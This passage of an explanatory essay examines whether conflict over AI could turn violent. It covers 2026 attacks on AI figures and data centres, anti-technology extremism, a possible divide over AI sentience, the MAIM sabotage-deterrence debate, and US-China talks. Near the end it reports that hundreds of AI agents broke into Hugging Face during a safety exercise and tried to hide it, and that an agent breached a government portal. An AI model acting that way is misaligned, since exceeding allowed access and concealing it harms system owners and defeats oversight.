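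Moynihan thinks AI could pose extreme risks despite these similarities, and an idea with religious origins can still be true. But he warns that people may stretch a reasonable concern about extinction into a complete story about the purpose of history, because religion taught their ancestors to expect one. Few people will bargain over the purpose of history, so such a story would also make compromise harder.

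However, similar organisation is probably a better predictor of violence than similar ideas. Most people who dislike AI don't belong to groups like the congregations that helped to raise troops in France, and no creed forbids them from using a chatbot.

The AI safety community in the San Francisco Bay Area is the closest parallel to a religious congregation, as its members often share houses, employers and friends. At least one violent group has broken away from it. Police have linked this small group, the Zizians, to several killings between 2022 and 2025, including that of a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. The known victims were not AI developers, so these were not attacks on the industry. But they show that a few isolated people with intense beliefs can become dangerous without a large movement behind them.

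### Attacks and threats

Early on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had recently backed a controversial project. He and his son were unharmed, according to *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026). Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) reports that police described the shooting as isolated.

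Four days later an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who they say then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Abrams writes that Moreno-Gama had a manifesto about AI's threat to humanity and a list of AI leaders to kill. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

Police later looked for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, describes a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout. Such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the suspect's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

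Two days after the firebombing, police arrested a man and a woman for allegedly firing a gun outside Altman's house. Some people on social media praised the firebomber. The Week reports that Moreno-Gama himself had written about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. Such praise could encourage imitators even if no organisation recruits them.

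Other cases have a weaker or less certain connection with AI:

- **Washington, June 2026.** The FBI announced that it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. One suspect had allegedly been in contact with an anti-government group whose many grievances included the water that data centres use.
- **Mesa, Arizona, June 2026.** A man allegedly put an explosive device on an electricity substation that serves data centres, burned himself and called the emergency services. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) puts the damage at $150,000 and gives a trial date of 10 March 2027. The choice of target suggests a motive but does not prove one, since people attack substations for other reasons.
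- **Montreal, September 2026.** About ten people smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute, and somebody sprayed "burn the data centers" on a wall. Vandals also damaged the offices of an AI company nearby. Police questioned one woman and released her without conditions, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*.

In Germany, sabotage has had wider effects. A far-left network that uses the name Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed an arson attack that cut power to Tesla's factory near Berlin in March 2024. In January 2026, a fire on a cable bridge left about 45,000 Berlin households without electricity in freezing weather, some for days. A letter in the group's name claimed responsibility and included AI's energy use in a longer list of grievances about capitalism and fossil fuels. Given that list, the group would probably have attacked something even without AI.

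Threats are more common than attacks. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials across the United States and arrests at public meetings. Wilkins reports that "scores" of people have been arrested. Many of them had defied officials or disrupted a meeting, which is very different from shooting at a councillor's house.

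The main campaign groups have tried to distance themselves from violence. PauseAI requires its protesters to be peaceful. In November 2025 Stop AI broke with one of its founders after he allegedly assaulted another member, and warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI's response is encouraging because it came from one of the more radical groups and protected companies that the group wants to shut down.

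### Research on anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines* (2025), calls anti-technology extremism "a cross-cutting ideological current". Hostility to technology has appeared among anarchists, radical environmentalists and ecofascists, who combine environmentalism with racism. Because it is spread across several ideologies rather than concentrated in one movement, the danger is harder for police to recognise. These divisions also limit how large an armed force could become, since anarchists and ecofascists may both burn power cables but are unlikely to serve under the same commander.

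Abrams thinks AI is changing this by turning opposition to technology into a worldview of its own. The manifesto that police say they found on Moreno-Gama supports her claim, since it was about AI itself. The Indianapolis note is weaker evidence, because its author objected to data centres and may have had no opinion about superintelligence.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, sorts the grievances that AI creates into three kinds: changes to the economy, changes to the power of governments and institutions, and damage to social and personal life. He also names two problems that make violence more likely. The "accountability gap" is that people cannot tell who is responsible when AI harms them, and the "tempo problem" is that the technology changes faster than laws or courts can respond. A person who lost a job to AI might therefore have nobody to sue, and might expect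 any new law to come too late.

The tempo problem is a version of the deadline that makes bargaining harder. The way the AI industry talks may add to the pressure. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports a warning that describing AI as inevitable can make people desperate.

Heavy surveillance of lawful opponents could make matters worse, because some protesters who find themselves under suspicion may conclude that lawful protest is useless. Abrams writes that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible threat to national security. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes similar monitoring by a company. Companies whose leaders receive death threats have good reason to watch for planned attacks. Abrams recommends looking narrowly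 for signs of violent intent and answering public complaints with regulation. Fourteen states were considering a temporary halt to data-centre construction when she wrote in June.

### What a war would still need

So far there has been at most a campaign of violence, the lowest of the three levels, and even that term may overstate it. Nobody died in the American and Canadian incidents of 2026 described above. The attackers seem to have had different aims, and there is little sign that they worked together. A single assassination would change the public mood without creating an army.

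Opponents of AI hold no territory. Georgia, Texas and Ohio all have data centres, and each has residents who want more of them and residents who want none. State governments are the closest thing either side has to a territorial base, since several have passed AI laws that the industry wants Congress to override. That dispute somewhat resembles the one over slavery in the western territories, but the states are pursuing it through legal action and votes.

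Neither camp has armed units. The largest attack in this record involved about ten people breaking windows. Some companies employ guards to protect their offices and executives, but these guards could not conquer or govern territory. There is also no sign that governors, generals or police chiefs are ready to use force over AI.

Defections by officials would be a more serious warning than further attacks by individuals. A governor who sent the National Guard to close a data centre in defiance of a federal court would bring the dispute closer to war, even if nobody fired a shot.

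The election results probably reduced the danger for now, because opponents of AI have new allies in Congress. But if Congress passes nothing while AI keeps improving, the most frightened opponents will have more reason to think that elections cannot work in time.

### A second divide, over whether AI systems can suffer

Most of the quarrel over AI is about its possible effects on people, but another dispute is beginning over whether people may be mistreating AI systems. In a 2024 interview with the Guardian, Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, warned of "social ruptures" between those who believe that AI systems can feel and those who do not. The believers would accuse the skeptics of cruelty, and the skeptics would reply that the believers had fallen for an illusion.

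Evidence may not settle whether AI systems feel anything. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch explains that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including descriptions of pain and pleasure, so they can produce convincing signs of feeling whether or not they have any. He calls this the gaming problem. Researchers can learn something from animal behaviour such as tending a wound, because animals have not learned from human writing which signs people find convincing.

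*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five American adults in 2023 believed some existing AI systems were sentient. If AI systems were sentient, 38 per cent would support giving them legal rights, but 69 per cent wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reports a survey of 300 Americans in which about two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. People who used it more often were more likely to think so. If using AI causes this belief, more people will hold it as AI spreads.

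This divide would cut across the existing one. Someone who thinks AI systems suffer might join the pause campaigners in trying to stop companies from building more of them, but oppose those campaigners when they wanted to delete a dangerous system. The supporters of AI would split too, since companies that sell AI labour have a strong interest in customers feeling no guilt about using it. As long as the two divides cut across each other, the new one may make it harder for either existing camp to unite.

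On its own, a dispute over AI suffering would look much like the one over abortion. People would disagree about whether something has a moral claim on them, and most of those defending it would not be in danger themselves. But money could make the dispute more like the one over slavery, because AI companies would lose a great deal of it if the law treated their systems as beings with interests of their own, just as slaveholders stood to lose their wealth.

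The legal status of AI could also come to vary from place to place. In 2024, Utah barred its government from recognising an AI system as a legal person. If another state gave AI systems some protection, an activist could copy one there and refuse to return it, leading to a dispute between the two states somewhat like those over people who escaped from slavery. However, no sizeable movement is yet demanding rights for AI, and both sides of this argument have far less money and far fewer members than the groups already fighting over AI.

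## How a dispute over AI could set states against each other

A major war over AI would most likely need governments on both sides, because no other group in a rich country has an army. Two governments that want advanced AI might fight over who gets it first, or a government that thinks nobody should have it might attack one that keeps building it.

Only a war to stop AI would be the kind of ideological war de Garis predicted. A war between rival builders would look more like the wars between the Valois and the Habsburgs, two Catholic dynasties that wanted the same territory. But the motives could mix. A government that is building AI may sincerely fear that a careless rival will lose control of it, and a government may start to take the dangers seriously once it has fallen behind.

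### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known account of how rival builders might end up fighting is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm every other country, including those with nuclear weapons. Other countries would have little reason to believe a promise not to do so, so they would rather wreck the project than let it finish, which is the logic of preventive war.

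The authors expect this threat to keep the peace. If every government knows that its rivals will sabotage a bid for superintelligence, none has much reason to make one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The sabotage would become more severe in steps:

| Step | What a state would do | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
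| Espionage | Find out how far a rival's project has got | Little, since states already spy on each other |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to spoil the training of an AI system | The rival may blame the wrong country |
| Open cyberattack | Shut down the cooling or power supply of a data centre | Retaliation in kind |
| Physical attack | Destroy data centres | War with the rival |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI | A major war, possibly a nuclear one |

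The policy researcher Oscar Delaney reviews the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and adds that a state might even assassinate leading AI researchers, or set off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across the United States. He thinks attacks become much less likely as they become more severe.

MAIM seems less stable than nuclear deterrence, because a state might have to carry out its threat repeatedly, and each attack could start a war. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and its threat succeeds if it never has to act. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a state acts before the danger arrives, much as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme.

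### Why the threats might not keep the peace

To deter a rival's AI development, a government must be able to observe it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is harder than the MAIM proposal allows. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the assumption that states would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

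Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, which begins when AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections the gap is months to years, that AI companies guard their secrets badly, and that intelligence agencies have strong reason to watch them. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

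An unclear red line may restrain a cautious government, but a bolder one could advance in steps too small to justify a war, as in Fearon's model of gradual concessions. A nervous rival might also attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their own proposals, which include inspections and continuing talks about what each side will tolerate. This is a fair defence of the proposals, but it implies that the rivalry is dangerous with or without them.

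It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether it could deny a rival progress at all. As an example with invented figures, suppose a country doubles its stock of AI chips every year and an attack destroys nine-tenths of them. If the factories keep delivering, they add as many chips over the next year as the country had before the attack, leaving it with 1.1 times its original stock. The attack has delayed the country by less than a year and may have started a war.

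Attacks on the chip supply would do more lasting damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply for months or years. But most of the best AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so an attack there would add the rivalry over AI to the dispute already most likely to bring the United States and China to war. A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI facilities. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting.

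Better defences could increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to protect their projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should support remote data centres without the strongest cybersecurity. But a data centre that foreign agencies can disrupt is probably also easier for criminals to attack, and few governments would choose to leave their most valuable technology exposed.

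It is also unclear where the sabotage would end. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a government which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project and reveal its owner's intentions, after which other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Any war would begin at that stage, but they do not say what the steps are.

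Delaney puts numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

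Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the threat of sabotage restrains the United States. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China's attacks succeed and the United States refuses to back down. Many such confrontations would still stop short of a major war, and the figures are one analyst's guesses. But they suggest that the plan could carry a serious risk of dangerous failure even if it has a fair chance of working.

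China might have good reasons never to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. A country that expects to catch up, or to steal what it needs, has no reason to risk a war. Superintelligence might also fail to disarm a nuclear power. Delaney notes that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable all its missiles might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

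Countries further behind in AI could be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best systems. Russia has fewer alternatives than China, which can respond to an American lead by building faster.

Other researchers would rather reduce the reward for attacking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend making the whole AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which is nearly the opposite of leaving it vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China restrain themselves and reassure each other instead of threatening war. Reassurance would be difficult if either side thought the other was trying to keep its lead. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent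 AI*, an article in Time by the researchers who proposed MAIM, tells American readers that MAIM is designed to "maintain strategic advantage". A Chinese official who read that might doubt that the restraint would be mutual.

### Enforcing a ban

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems. He wanted governments to track all advanced AI chips and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not agreed to the halt. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He later stressed that he meant force by governments under a treaty, not attacks by individuals.

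Yudkowsky and Soares set out a fuller version in their 2025 book. Under their proposal, nobody could own more than a handful of the most powerful chips without international monitoring. If a country began building a forbidden data centre, the other powers would first ask it to stop and explain that they feared for their lives. If it refused, they would destroy the site by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional bombing, even if its owner threatened to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a data centre that produced superintelligence could kill more people than a nuclear war.

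The argument is consistent, given its assumptions. But the country under attack would presumably not believe its machine was that dangerous, or it would not be building it. It would see foreign powers bombing its most valuable industry and might well conclude that their talk of extinction was a pretext.

Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's safe systems. Because the members would not trust each other, the agreement depends heavily on verification. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. *An international treaty to implement a global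 compute cap* (2023) had earlier proposed a worldwide moratorium that drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Those treaties are not encouraging models of enforcement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agencies which monitor nuclear and chemical programmes can only report violations to the United Nations Security Council, which decides what to do. The Council deadlocked over Syria's use of chemical weapons. The United States and China, the two countries that an AI treaty would most need to restrain, can both veto the Council's decisions.

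States have sometimes enforced weapons limits by force, with different results. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor and killed eleven people. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely to remove weapons that turned out not to exist, and the war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 people. Intelligence about AI could be just as poor, since an illegal training run would look much like a data centre's ordinary work.

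The danger of an enforced ban depends mainly on who stays outside it. If the United States and China both joined, the remaining countries would be much weaker, and most would probably comply or suffer a limited strike. If either refused, enforcing the ban would mean attacking a nuclear-armed great power and risking the war that de Garis describes. The MIRI draft calls for a coalition led by both countries, which would also remove much of their reason to race, so it is less likely to lead to war than its critics might assume.

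### Where governments stand

No government appears to want that role. The countries with the most advanced AI are competing to build more of it, and others mostly want to regulate it, attract investment in it or avoid depending on foreigners for it.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China sounds more cautious. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a foreign ministry spokesman says the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. But China is also trying to narrow the American lead, and international limits usually hold back the leader more than the runner-up.

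The European Union regulates AI without trying to stop it. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places extra duties on companies that make the most powerful models. The Act does not cover military uses. Many governments elsewhere support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but such a treaty would limit one use of AI rather than its development.

Officials who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously may still not conclude that its development has to stop. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Marine Corps University Press, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares at length and calls AI the greatest weapon system humans will ever create. Yet he wants the "Free World" to win the race and then avoid the danger. If other military planners reason the same way, greater fear of AI could make governments develop it faster.

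### Talks between the United States and China

In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little more cooperation followed until 2026. The two countries then moved fairly quickly:

- **May, Beijing.** Trump and Xi agreed to open talks between their governments on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, particularly wanted to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.
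- **September, Washington.** They announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the agreement). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.
- **Early November.** Bessent said that the dialogue had begun. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, he says he expects the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.
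- **19 November, Shenzhen.** Xi and Trump met for the third time that year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The incident channel still lacked important details when the leaders announced it. A Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to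 the most that US-China relations will allow.

These talks could prevent a war that starts by mistake. They do much less to ease the fear that one side will gain a permanent advantage, because neither country has offered to limit what it builds. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Export controls, like sabotage, are meant to slow a rival, though they are milder.

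### Data centres as targets in war

Armed forces have already attacked data centres. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel bombed Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* calls the strikes some of the first direct hits on a major cloud company's facilities during military action. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reports that the Emirates' stock market closed for two days because of computer failures, though the war might have closed it anyway.

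In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Iran said it was retaliating for American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin (Williams, *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, 2026). It was not enforcing any limit on AI that the American or Emirati governments had accepted. Amazon's sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026).

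Iran attacked the data centres for much the same reasons that armies attack ports and power stations. They belonged to an American company, they were within range, and many businesses depended on them. The strikes are therefore not evidence of a war over AI, but they weaken the argument that such a war is unlikely because attacking a civilian data centre is too far outside normal practice for any government to consider. Hitting a company's building in Texas during peacetime would still be a much more extreme step than hitting one in Bahrain during a war.

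### How a quarrel at home could reach governments

An election could put opponents of AI in charge of an army. In the United States this would probably not lead to war, because a president who wanted AI stopped could close a large share of the world's most advanced projects by enforcing laws at home. China would remain a problem, but the president could offer it a great deal in return for halting its own projects. A small country that turned against AI would have less to bargain with, but also little military power. A nuclear-armed country with a weak AI industry is again the worrying exception, because it could threaten others and would give up little by demanding a ban.

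Elections can also undo agreements. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant it warmly, but his term ends in January 2029. A Chinese planner has to think about his successor, as white Southerners thought about Lincoln's successor.

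A disaster could turn a government against AI much faster than an election could, as accidents have turned countries against nuclear power. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radiation across Europe, Italy voted against nuclear power and closed its reactors. Germany decided to close its own after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Neighbouring France kept dozens running, and Germany did not threaten to attack them. A country can fear a technology enough to abandon it and still tolerate it across the border. AI may be harder to tolerate, because some people believe it could kill everyone on Earth, and few Germans believed that about French reactors.

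An AI accident could also look like an attack. VOA mentions that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a plot. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had lost control of its software or the American government was using it to spy. An incident channel would help only if Beijing believed the American explanation.

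Foreign governments might also support one camp in another country's quarrel, as Spain did in France. Owen's cases suggest that they are most likely to do so when people in many countries are divided over the same question. A government that wanted to slow a rival could fund or publicize that country's opponents of AI. The Soviet Union and East Germany supported parts of the Western peace movement in the 1980s, though most of its members needed no encouragement. This support did not bring war closer, but it helped the movement's enemies dismiss all of it as foreign.

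Covert violence would be more dangerous than money. Delaney suggests that China might secretly hire American criminals to cut cables or damage the power supply at data centres. Because the damage could look just like the work of domestic extremists, investigators might blame local activists for a foreign state's attack, or blame a foreign state for a fire that activists had set.
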